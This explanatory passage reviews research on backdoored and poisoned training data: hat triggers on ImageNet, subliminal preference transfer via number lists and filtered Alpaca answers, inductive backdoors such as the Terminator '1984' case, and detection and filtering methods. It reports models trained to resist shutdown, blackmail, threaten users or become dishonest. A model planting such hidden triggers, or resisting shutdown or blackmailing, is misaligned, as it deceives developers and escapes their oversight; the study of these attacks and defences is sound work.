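*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can find every kind of backdoor without assumptions about the data. Suppose many of the cats in a collection of photographs wear hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats in, or the cats may really have worn them. If the pictures and labels are the same in both cases, a detector that uses only these must give the same answer. The counts in the refund example were ambiguous in the same way.

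Their evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered collection was more likely to label other pictures "cat" when they added a hat. They also found a similar trigger without changing the training data. Pasting a small tennis ball onto a picture could make a classifier label it "tennis ball", because the classifier had learned to do so from the training pictures with that label. They cite earlier work that found the same for antlers and deer.

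According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every existing defence relies on an assumption, stated or unstated. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activity. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it.

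A developer who wants to remove every misleading correlation may not care whether an attacker planted it, but must still distinguish misleading features from useful ones. A classifier should use the ball to recognise a picture of a tennis ball, but should not use a hat to recognise a cat. As with Eisenstein's pizza example, counting how often a feature appears with a label cannot show which features the classifier should use.

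### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure strength by how much one more example changes the trained model. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when the training data contain exactly k other examples with it. The output here is a measure of how strongly the classifier prefers the label attached to the example. The strength at k is

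s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it noticeably changes a classifier's output on other inputs with that feature. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it can noticeably improve the classifier's answers for that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it changes very little. An effective backdoor has to be fairly strong. If 750 poisoned images raise the output from −5 to 5, each adds 10/750 on average, or about 0.013, so the backdoor's strength must reach at least that average at some point as the images are added. If a natural feature with equally many examples were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a detector to flag the weaker one instead.

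Their detector has four steps:

1. **Train many classifiers.** Each one learns from a different random half of the images.
2. **Estimate influence.** For every image, a linear formula predicts the classifiers' outputs on that image from which other images were in their training data. The weights in the formula estimate how much each training image contributes.
3. **Find groups.** A search looks for groups of images that strongly raise the outputs on one another, as images with a shared trigger do.
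4. **Delete.** The detector removes the images that turn up most often in such groups.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with eight combinations of trigger and amount of poison. Before filtering, the classifiers correctly labelled between 11% and 76% of the pictures with a trigger. After filtering, they correctly labelled between 83% and 85% in all eight tests. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 87% to between 83% and 85%. An older detector, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better than this filter in six tests, but in the hardest test accuracy on triggered pictures was only 71%.

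The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by training on random 30% subsets instead. They could diagnose the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, but a developer with an unknown corpus would not have that information.

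The method also deletes a lot of clean data. In most tests it removed a tenth of the training set, or 5,000 images, although in some only 750 were poisoned. If nobody had poisoned the data, it would still have removed the strongest features it found, which might be useful. Training 100,000 classifiers per test is feasible for small images but not for large language models. The assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature also suits a dataset with one planted trigger better than a corpus with thousands of weak accidental correlations, none of which has to stand out.

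### Numbers that carry a preference

Each of the cat pictures contains a hat that a detector could look for, but in subliminal learning no single example contains anything suspicious. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it write data unrelated to animals, such as lists of numbers. Another model, the student, then learned from the lists and began to prefer the same animal.

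Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, repeated the experiment with nine animals and four small open models. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers, so the training data for an owl-loving student would look like "345, 210, 789, 432". Such a list contains nothing that a filter for animal words, toxicity or poor quality is meant to remove, and a human reader would not see any connection to owls.

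The original method is less reliable than this example suggests. It clearly worked in only one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, and it failed for whole statements, such as the claim that AI is superior to humans. It also usually requires a student model that is closely related to the teacher. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect nearly disappears when a Qwen model learns from data written by GPT-4o. Other researchers have also transferred misalignment this way, but Morgulis and Hewitt describe the effect as modest and diffuse.

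The results were stronger when the researchers gave the teacher its preference through a fixed vector instead of instructions in words. They added this vector, a list of numbers that represents the bias, to the teacher's internal activity while it wrote. All four student models acquired the preferences and became more likely to produce the target statements, although the probabilities remained low.

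This version also suggests a way to examine a dataset as a whole. Morgulis and Hewitt froze a model and trained only a single vector to help it reproduce the lists. This vector closely resembled the one they had used on the teacher. When they added it to the model's activity on neutral prompts, the model's answers revealed the hidden preference. The lists therefore contained a recognisable trace of the bias, though no filter that reads them one by one would find it. The bias was easier to find this way because the researchers had planted it as a vector. An accidental bias in text from many writers may not leave such a clear trace.

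### Short answers from a biased model

Lists of random numbers are unusual training data. Draganov and colleagues tested a similar effect with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 everyday instructions that developers have often used for post-training. They told the teacher to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. They then deleted answers that mentioned the target or hinted at it, using about 100 word patterns for each target and a language model as judge. The remaining answers were ordinary. In the pro-UK data, for instance, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary."

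The students included GPT-4.1 and two open models from different developers. After training, the researchers asked each 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, depending on the target. Models trained on similar data from an unbiased teacher almost never named the target. In nearly every combination, those trained on the biased teacher's answers named it in a large share of cases, even when teacher and student came from different families.

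They then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, some of which assumed far more knowledge than a real developer would have. For one, they told the judge the target and exactly how the attack worked. For another, a different model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often two of the students named the target, in percent. Random deletion of 10% of the data serves as the comparison:

| Target | GPT-4.1: random deletion | Informed judge | Rewriting | GPT-4.1 mini: random deletion | Informed judge | Rewriting |
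|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, which lowered the average over the eight cases only from 58% to 51%. But rewriting lowered it to 36%, a considerable reduction, though far from enough. The individual figures are imprecise because each is based on about 50 questions.

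The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the answers. Some were plausible catches, such as a list of things people forget to buy for a party that included the British term "bin liners". But deleting the flagged answers made little difference, so the remaining ones must have caused most of the effect.

Two features of the test may have lowered the detection rates. The judge was the same model that had already screened the data, and the researchers had discarded everything it scored above zero. They also counted every answer from the biased teacher as poisoned, including answers that an unbiased teacher would have given too, such as "Madrid" for the capital of Spain. No filter could or should flag such an answer. The students' behaviour after filtering is better evidence, and it clearly shows that filtering failed. Even a classifier that the researchers had trained on poisoned examples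 for the same four targets stopped only the Stalin version. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

Filtering worked when the judge knew what to look for. In reconstructions of two other attacks, in which harmless multiple-choice answers carried a code, a judge given the code book removed every attack example and no clean ones. In the Alpaca data, nobody could tell the judge which words mattered.

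### The share matters, and so does the question

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers.

The simple model of the shop's refusals suggests why the two results differ. Clean data barely change v, the weight of a rare trigger. But a general liking for Catholicism needs no trigger and is more like b, which every ordinary answer to a similar question moves back towards normal. If that is right, clean data protect better against a general preference than against a rare trigger, and a few biased answers in a very large corpus may have little effect. But 40% of the answers in the compared datasets were poisoned, so the comparison does not show what happens when the share is one in a thousand.

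The effect also depended on how open-ended the prompts were. The researchers sorted the Alpaca prompts by how many different good answers they allow. With 5,000 of the most open prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 moderately open ones, it did so less than 20% of the time. Biased answers to narrow questions still had some effect. Adding them to the biased answers to open questions worked better than adding clean data, perhaps because the clean data counteracted the preference.

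The effect can also depend on a cue. In half of one dataset's examples, the prompt leaned faintly towards Reagan and the answer leaned faintly towards Catholicism. Models trained on it named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting prevented this. The researchers had much less success when Catholicism was the cue and Reagan the favourite.

That was one of several failures. GPT-4.1 could not produce effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because its training stopped it from adopting the role. Among three additional student models, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers but Catholicism in only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. In a test with 30 other public figures, the effect varied between figures in ways the researchers couldn't predict, though it appeared for more of them in larger models.

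The setting is realistic in one respect, because developers often train models on other models' answers. The smaller DeepSeek model in CrowdStrike's test, which was trained on R1's answers, may be a natural case, although those answers may have expressed R1's political biases openly. But the Alpaca experiments are extreme in one way, because a single instruction biased every answer, whereas text from many authors has many biases that partly cancel out.

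### What carries the preference?

If researchers knew how the preference passes from teacher to student, they might be able to build a filter for it. Morgulis and Hewitt describe several competing explanations of subliminal learning:

- **Entangled words.** Zur and colleagues argue that a model's output layer cannot keep all words fully separate, so a higher probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Learning those numbers then makes "owl" more likely.
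- **Close choices.** Schrodi and colleagues point to positions where several continuations are about equally good, and where the teacher's bias decides between them. Over thousands of examples, these small decisions add up.
- **A copied direction.** Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to the teacher acts like a vector added to its activity, and that fine-tuning installs a similar vector in the student.

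The way particular words become entangled with particular numbers should be specific to one model, which fits the failures to transfer a preference between unrelated models. It cannot easily explain the Alpaca results, where the preference transferred between model families and partly survived rewriting. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all models learn some of the same associations from human text, such as the turns of phrase that accompany admiration for a country. This would also explain why open-ended questions work better, since they leave more room for such phrasing. But they have not identified the phrases, and they consider the cause unresolved.

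Two experiments with vectors gave opposite results. Morgulis and Hewitt found that a teacher passed on its bias better when the bias came from an added vector than when it came from a written instruction. When Draganov and colleagues used a vector, their students usually named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time, even though the training answers were unfiltered and some openly praised the target. The results may be compatible, because the methods differed. Morgulis and Hewitt trained their vector to produce the target words and used lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues averaged the difference between biased and normal activity in a small Gemma model, used everyday Alpaca instructions, and trained a larger Gemma model and OLMo 2. Number lists and Alpaca answers may also carry preferences in different ways.

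Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Some had concluded that it needs a particular kind of optimiser, or that it occurs only when a developer trains a small set of added weights. Morgulis and Hewitt found that their version needs neither, so a developer can't rely on the choice of training method to prevent it.

### Associations that are absent from the data

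The biased answers at least came from a model that had the preference the students acquired. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe datasets that contain no examples of the final behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated bird names. Afterwards it behaved in other contexts as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph, which did not appear in the data, as a major recent invention.

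A second experiment used the *Terminator* films. In the first film, a machine arrives in 1984 to kill someone, and in the sequel a similar machine protects people. The researchers trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the second machine. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the first. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from what it learned about the films in pretraining, instead of memorising them from examples. A filter that searched the fine-tuning data for harmful goals would find none, and a count of what appears with "1984" in that data would find no harmful association.

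Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under one hypothesis / probability under the other).

To apply this to the birds with invented numbers, suppose the model could be a modern assistant, a 19th-century speaker, or a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds. The last two would each give an old name with a probability of 90%, and the ordinary assistant with a probability of 1%. Each old name then multiplies the odds against the ordinary assistant by 90, so 20 of them practically rule it out. They don't change the odds between the other two, which predict the data equally well, so the choice between those depends on how plausible each was beforehand. Pretraining text includes many 19th-century authors and hardly anyone who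 is modern in every respect except birds, so the broader change, to a 19th-century speaker, is more likely.

By the same calculation, the solution would be to add examples rather than delete them. A single modern answer to a question about technology might have a probability of 99% under the narrow hypothesis and 1% under the broad one, which would shift the odds towards the narrow one by a factor of 99. As with the poisonous fish recipes, though, adding examples might only confine the behaviour to certain prompts. The explanation is useful for thinking about such cases but hard to test, because a neural network doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and nobody has independently measured the probability of each hypothesis under the model before fine-tuning.

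Betley, Cocola and colleagues did not test any filters, but Draganov and colleagues tested two on related datasets from the same work. One dataset contains answers that match Hitler's biography, and the other is about Israeli dishes and gives a model a pro-Israel slant. A judge given a description of the attack removed all the poisoned examples from both datasets and almost no clean ones. A filter for unusual word frequencies, calibrated on clean data, removed all of the Hitler answers but none of the examples about Israeli dishes. These data are therefore easy to recognise for someone who already knows the effect, but it is hard to think of the effect beforehand. If the association is accidental, nobody can give the judge a description of it.

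The datasets are also easy to notice as a whole. A list of old bird names would look strange in a post-training mix, and in a large corpus the same names would appear among many modern texts about birds. The experiments show that fine-tuning can cause behaviour that is absent from the fine-tuning data, but they do not measure how often ordinary data have this effect.

### Predicting side effects by reading the data

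Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for less conspicuous datasets. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. They then ran automated searches for small datasets that cause one of these behaviours, read like normal post-training data, and give no hint of the effect. The searches produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

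Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets caused more than one, so a random guess was right half the time. The 21 participants whose answers counted were right in 63% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right in 86%. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and the model in 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

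The 86% overstates how well the model understood the data. About 67% of the datasets in the study made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have beaten the human participants. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The participants spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset. Since every dataset had a side effect, the study did not test the ability to tell risky data from harmless data, which a filter has to do first.

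Ye and colleagues searched for the datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also caused the intended behaviour in all five other models they tried. Surprising effects transferred less reliably, with a share of 84% for datasets whose effect the automated judges predicted correctly and 53% for those whose effect every judge got wrong. Even after training, the behaviours were often uncommon, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training on the same data.

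The collection is little evidence of how often ordinary datasets mislead a reader, because the searches selected for data that do. Ye and colleagues do cite a case that nobody constructed. Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest. The data looked like ordinary post-training material, and the problem was discovered only after the model's release.

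## How far can better curation reduce these correlations?

Curation works best on correlations that someone has noticed and traced to particular examples. It is much less effective against broad habits, such as presenting both sides of every question, because a model can pick these up from almost any post-training data. Curation can also create correlations, since every new source or filter changes which features occur together.

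### Auditing the whole mix

Murray and colleagues warn that a post-training mix may never be checked as a whole. A correlation can be absent from every chunk and still appear in the mix.

Tülu 3's habit of answering LaTeX with sympy code may be such a case. Imagine a million examples in the same proportions as its training data. The mathematics dataset responsible supplies 68,000 of them, with LaTeX in 23% of its prompts and sympy in 65% of its answers. Suppose that LaTeX and sympy are independent within that dataset, that 0.07% of all other prompts contain LaTeX, and that no other answers use sympy. The share of answers with sympy is then:

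| | All prompts | Prompts with LaTeX |
|---|---|---|
| That dataset alone | 65% | 65% |
| Whole mix | 4.4% | 62% |

The one dataset on its own shows no link between LaTeX and sympy, but in the mix of datasets, sympy is 14 times as common after LaTeX as it is overall. Part of that gap is legitimate because LaTeX signals mathematics and sympy is a tool for mathematics, so a fair comparison would use only mathematics prompts.

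An audit of the whole mix could go like this:

1. Record where every example came from, including its template and the person or model that wrote the answer.
2. Describe the features of each prompt and answer, using simple rules for layout and a language model for things like tone.
3. For each task, compare P(behaviour | feature) with P(behaviour) across all the chunks.
4. For the largest gaps, ask whether the behaviour ought to change if somebody changed only that feature.
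5. Change the data where the answer is no, by varying the format, adding counterexamples, rewriting answers or deleting examples.
6. Retrain, and compare the model's answers with and without the feature.

The third step produces far more suspicious correlations than people can review. If a developer sorted prompt features and answer features into 25,000 clusters each, as TURF does, they would have 625 million pairs to compare. Even if no prompt feature were related to any answer feature, about 840,000 pairs would have a z-score above 3 by chance. The developer would have to start with the pairs that have both a large gap and many examples, and would miss some of the rarer correlations.

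Some correlations take much more work to remove than others. For LaTeX, a developer could add the markup to prompts in the other mathematics datasets, which requires no new answers. Removing it from the one dataset where it is common would also break the correlation, but the model would then see hardly any LaTeX during post-training.

Counterexamples can be expensive. If n examples contain a cue, a of them show the behaviour, and q is the rate the developer wants, the number of counterexamples needed is

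a/q − n.

In the refund example, this gives 38/0.2 − 40 = 150. But if 250 examples all pair a cue with a behaviour that should occur only 1% of the time, it gives 24,750. Fewer may be enough in practice, since Souly and colleagues considerably weakened a planted backdoor with 100 well-chosen examples.

### Two repairs for one error

The best evidence for curation comes from Tülu 3's denials of true inventions. The roughly 250 examples behind these denials belong to coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples and different numbers of added questions about true inventions, with correct answers.

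Training the model on fewer false inventions made it reject fewer true ones, and so did training it on more true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so both repairs preserved the skill the examples were meant to teach.

The rest of coconot contributed too. When Murray and colleagues left the dataset out and varied only the invention examples, the model had a weaker general tendency to contradict users and denied fewer true inventions. An audit that searched for questions about inventors would find the 250 invention examples but miss the thousands of others that made the problem worse. In the model of the shop's refusals, the 250 examples raise v, the weight of the cue, and the rest of coconot raises b, the general tendency.

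The harmless phrase "I hope it is correct" allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could delete it from an answer without changing anything else. A model that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. When only some of the two-part problems in the fine-tuning data had the phrase, how often the model used it depended on how many had it and how many did not. The examples without the phrase made the model use it less often because they contained the cue for it, a two-part problem, whereas the safe recipes in the poisonous fish experiment did not contain the cue for the behavior tested there.

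Murray and colleagues find these results reassuring because a failure with an identifiable cause can in principle be fixed. They are right about failures like these, but they already knew what to repair. Their retraining also left out the later stages of post-training, which can change a learned behavior unpredictably.

### Deleting the suspects from Olmo 3's data

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to use data filtering to remove model behaviors whose source they did not know. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after mid-training, the 100-billion-token stage that follows general pretraining. To save money, they trained only a small set of added weights on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the official dataset for the next stage.

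They chose seven behaviours that differed before and after this fine-tuning: using bold text, giving both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they asked the model 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

Next, they ranked all 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. Methods for doing this go by the name of training-data attribution, and they tried four kinds:

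- An influence method called EKFAC uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affected the model's answers to the test questions.
- A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Rosser and Lee trained one per behaviour on answers that showed it strongly or not at all, then applied it to the training examples.
- Another method looks at how fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on questions that bring out the behaviour. Training examples with a similar shift get a high score.
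- Gemini 3 Flash read each example and scored it against a description of the behaviour.

They deleted the top 10% of the ranked examples, retrained the model and repeated the test, then did the same with the top 25%. They also compared these results with deleting the same number of examples at random, because less training of any kind makes a model less like an assistant, so a behaviour can fade even if the deleted examples had no particular connection to it.

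Targeted deletion was generally no better than random deletion, except for refusal. For example, deleting the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 50 examples (fewer than 0.2%) combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely become an assistant and scored like the original on the other behaviours too. In a longer test on giving both sides, Rosser and Lee deleted examples in stages, and the behaviour declined just as fast under random deletion.

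The probe and Gemini found examples whose deletion reduced refusal. A model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse, but it did after Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to its training data.

They also tried editing the data instead of deleting it. Bold text is easy to find because a pair of asterisks marks it, so they removed the asterisks from the training examples. The retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

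### A check with known bad data

The ranking methods might simply have been poor. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. They used each method to delete half of the mix:

| Method of deletion | Finance examples left | Chat examples left | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.72 |
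| Random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EKFAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Activity shift | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Gemini | 163 | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| Known source labels | 0 | 6,000 | 0.00 |

The methods can therefore find bad examples, at least when these come from one source and make up half of the data. However, the number of bad examples left in the data doesn't fully determine how the model behaves. EKFAC left in fewer finance examples than the activity method, but its model gave about twice as many misaligned answers.

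The last row also shows the value of recording sources. If each example had been labeled with its source, then once someone suspected the finance data, a developer could have deleted exactly the right half without any attribution method.

The zero for Gemini should be treated with some caution because Rosser and Lee tested with eight general questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that such questions can miss misalignment that depends on a cue. Gemini missed 163 finance examples, which make up 2.7% of the remaining mix. Questions closer to requests for financial advice would show whether the misalignment had gone or had only become conditional.

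### Why deletion changed so little

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. The behaviours may be spread thinly over all the data, as a preference was spread over the short answers in *Phantom Transfer*. Or the model may have had them before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character that almost any assistant data will bring out.

Several results favour the second explanation. Training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, produced most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of giving both sides. The tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker in these models. Mid-training had also included data from Tülu 3, which Olmo 3's developers reused in the later fine-tuning dataset. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning data may therefore have left a matching example in the mid-training data.

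When Rosser and Lee repeated the test on two behaviours with a version of Olmo 3 that had not been through mid-training, deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validated feelings.

Some of the original differences may reflect the model's failure to give usable answers rather than a difference in behaviour. Before fine-tuning, it gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% afterwards and 98% for the official version. A model that goes off topic will rarely give both sides of an issue. When Rosser and Lee made the original model begin its reasoning with "Okay," it moved closer to the fine-tuned one on most behaviours, and on some the gap closed completely.

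One reader objected that the work didn't cover filtering pretraining data, and the researchers agreed. Another did a quick replication of the bold-text test with Claude's help. In that version, removing bold from the data did reduce the model's use of it, provided that the edit covered the right data and not only the coding examples. The model also used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in Rosser and Lee's test, perhaps because the questions were different. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, but the bold-text test clearly needs to be repeated more carefully.

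Gemini's instructions may also have weakened its rankings. The instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance. Looking for these signs makes sense when the behavior is giving both sides, but they have little to do with bold text.

Most of the seven behaviours are general habits rather than responses to unusual cues, so the experiment is weak evidence about backdoor-like correlations. Tülu 3's false denials depended on a narrow kind of question, and deleting the matching examples helped. The Olmo 3 results are still evidence against the idea that a developer can clean only the last dataset and ignore the earlier ones.

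### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

When a teacher model writes the answers for post-training, its habits can be in all of them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, a June 2026 post by Google DeepMind researchers, studies three traits that Gemini acquires from imitating sample answers: negative emotion, confusion about the current date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the teacher, the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on Olmo's prompts, with answers from either a larger Gemini model or Olmo itself. Gemini 3 Flash still became confused about dates and blackmailed when it learned from the larger Gemini model's answers, but both traits disappeared when it learned from Olmo's.

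For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Negative emotion was harder to change. Deletion was probably less effective because it leaves the first teacher's habits in all the remaining answers, while a new answer from a different teacher works as a counterexample. Draganov and colleagues similarly found that rewriting answers reduced a hidden preference more than deleting suspicious ones.

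The blackmail result is less clear than the one about dates. The researchers think Olmo probably avoids blackmail because it is not capable enough, so training on Olmo's answers may remove the trait by making the student less capable too.

When training data consist of pairs of better and worse answers, developers can also swap the labels on a suspicious pair instead of deleting it. This teaches the model to prefer the answer it would otherwise have learned to avoid. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* applies both deletion and label swapping to 30,000 top-ranked pairs from the training data of OLMo 2, a model that had developed a harmful behaviour without deliberate poisoning. Swapping is riskier than deletion if the ranking is poor, because each wrongly flagged pair then teaches the model to prefer the worse answer.

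### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding data can create the kind of correlation that an audit is meant to find. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect disease in chest x-rays from four hospital datasets. They trained one classifier on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second, then tested both on x-rays from both sources. They divided the test x-rays into four groups, by source and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

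In 47 of 108 cases, adding a second dataset worsened performance on the worst-performing group, even though the test included x-rays from the added source. This happened because diseases are more common in some datasets than in others. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the x-rays in one dataset and 1.3% in another. When a developer combines the two, recognising the hospital helps a model predict the diagnosis.

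A network can easily recognise which hospital an x-ray came from. Given only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of the image, one network identified the correct source out of four 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly by using the hospital as a shortcut and fell for the others, as one would expect if the classifier had learned that shortcut.

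Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by removing healthy x-rays from the source with less disease until both sources had the same disease rate. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second dataset had hurt performance, but models trained on the balanced pair outperformed those trained on a single hospital's data in only 33 of the 47. Balancing also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a dataset had helped.

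The main drawback of balancing was probably the lost data. To raise the pneumonia rate from 1.3% to 6.8%, a developer must delete about four fifths of the 113,000 x-rays in that dataset. When Compton and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, the share of cases with a loss fell from 27% to 16%. Balancing can also fail because it equalises only the overall disease rates, so the hospital may still help predict disease among x-rays that look alike to the classifier.

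These were small image classifiers, so the exact figures should not be applied to language models. But the mechanism is the same as in the LaTeX example, where the chunk corresponds to the hospital and the formatting habit to the traces left by its scanner. This similarity is a good reason to repeat the audit whenever a new chunk is added to the training data.

### Filters that remove some people's text

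Filters can also create correlations. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported that the blocklist for the web corpus C4 removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that a quality classifier like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas.

Removing part of a group's text can create a misleading correlation in the rest. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages in a dialect and 9,000 in standard English, and half of each are complaints. A toxicity classifier gives a page one point for complaining and, wrongly, one point for being in the dialect. The filter deletes every page with two points, which removes all 500 dialect complaints and nothing else. Half of the standard English pages are still complaints, but none of the remaining dialect pages are. Dialect and complaints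 are now correlated, though they weren't before filtering.

Stricter filtering has had mixed effects on models' overall ability. In an early test with a GPT-like model, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering made the model worse at many tasks. It suggests that selecting too hard for a rough measure of quality lowers actual quality. Newer filters have done much better, and *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites two web datasets where filtering greatly improved performance. But a filter can raise average performance while removing most of what one group has written, so these gains don't refute the older criticism.

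### Removing a topic is easier

Filtering has worked better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove information relevant to biological weapons. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on 300 million tokens of papers about biological risks, from the same collection that supplied the test questions. The filtered models improved, but still did noticeably worse than an unfiltered model. EleutherAI doesn't expect this protection to survive unlimited training on good data, and hopes only that it will stop people who have little such data.

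Backdoor-like correlations are harder to filter out than dangerous topics for three reasons. A classifier can often recognise a page about dangerous viruses from its text, but a single mathematics answer cannot show that LaTeX and sympy occur together too often. A developer can also give up a whole topic, whereas LaTeX and sympy are both useful and only the link between them is unwanted. Finally, a few missed documents matter more when a model is learning a simple habit than when it is learning expert knowledge. The 300 million tokens that did not restore the missing biology knowledge are about 700 times the number of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents that taught models to write gibberish.

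An Anthropic researcher has questioned even topic filtering, saying that removing only very specific information about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do in those fields. Removing more would also remove useful science. Models that can search the internet may also find information they were never trained on, although they cannot look up a habit missing from the training data in the same way.

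### The price of a stricter filter

The cost of curation depends on the stage of training. Post-training datasets are small enough for a language model to read every example, as Gemini did with Rosser and Lee's 25,000. Gemini was the most expensive of their attribution methods across all the behaviours, but retraining the model after each deletion cost more than the attribution. Retraining a large model for every suspected cue would soon become unaffordable, so most repairs will have to rely on tests with smaller models. Tülu 3's habits appeared in all three sizes of the model, which suggests that such tests can be useful, though the strength of a habit varied.

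The main drawback of stricter filtering in pretraining is lost text. Developers have fewer different documents left, so they repeat them to fill the same training run. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* finds that heavy repetition brings diminishing returns whichever dataset a developer uses. Repetition also gives more weight to the couplings that survive filtering. Olmo 3's developers show the model their best web pages up to seven times, so a coupling that occurs in 40 of those pages can appear 280 times during training. The model probably learns less from seeing one page seven times than from seeing seven different pages, but a count of unique documents will still understate how often it sees the cue.

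## How can the remaining associations be found in a trained model?

An association is easy to confirm once testers know its cue, but random testing will usually miss it if the cue is rare. Most methods therefore try to narrow the search for the cue, using the training data, text the model has memorised, or the model's internal activity. These methods work well on backdoors that researchers planted, but much less well on more natural behaviour.

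### Why random testing misses them

If a model misbehaves on a random prompt with probability p, the chance that n independent prompts all get normal answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p,

so a tester needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. Suppose a cue occurs in one prompt in 10,000 and then produces bad answers 8.7% of the time, as the fishing-trip question did after GPT-4o's training on poisonous recipes. Then p is 0.0000087 and n is about 344,000. If every test prompt contained the cue, 33 would be enough.

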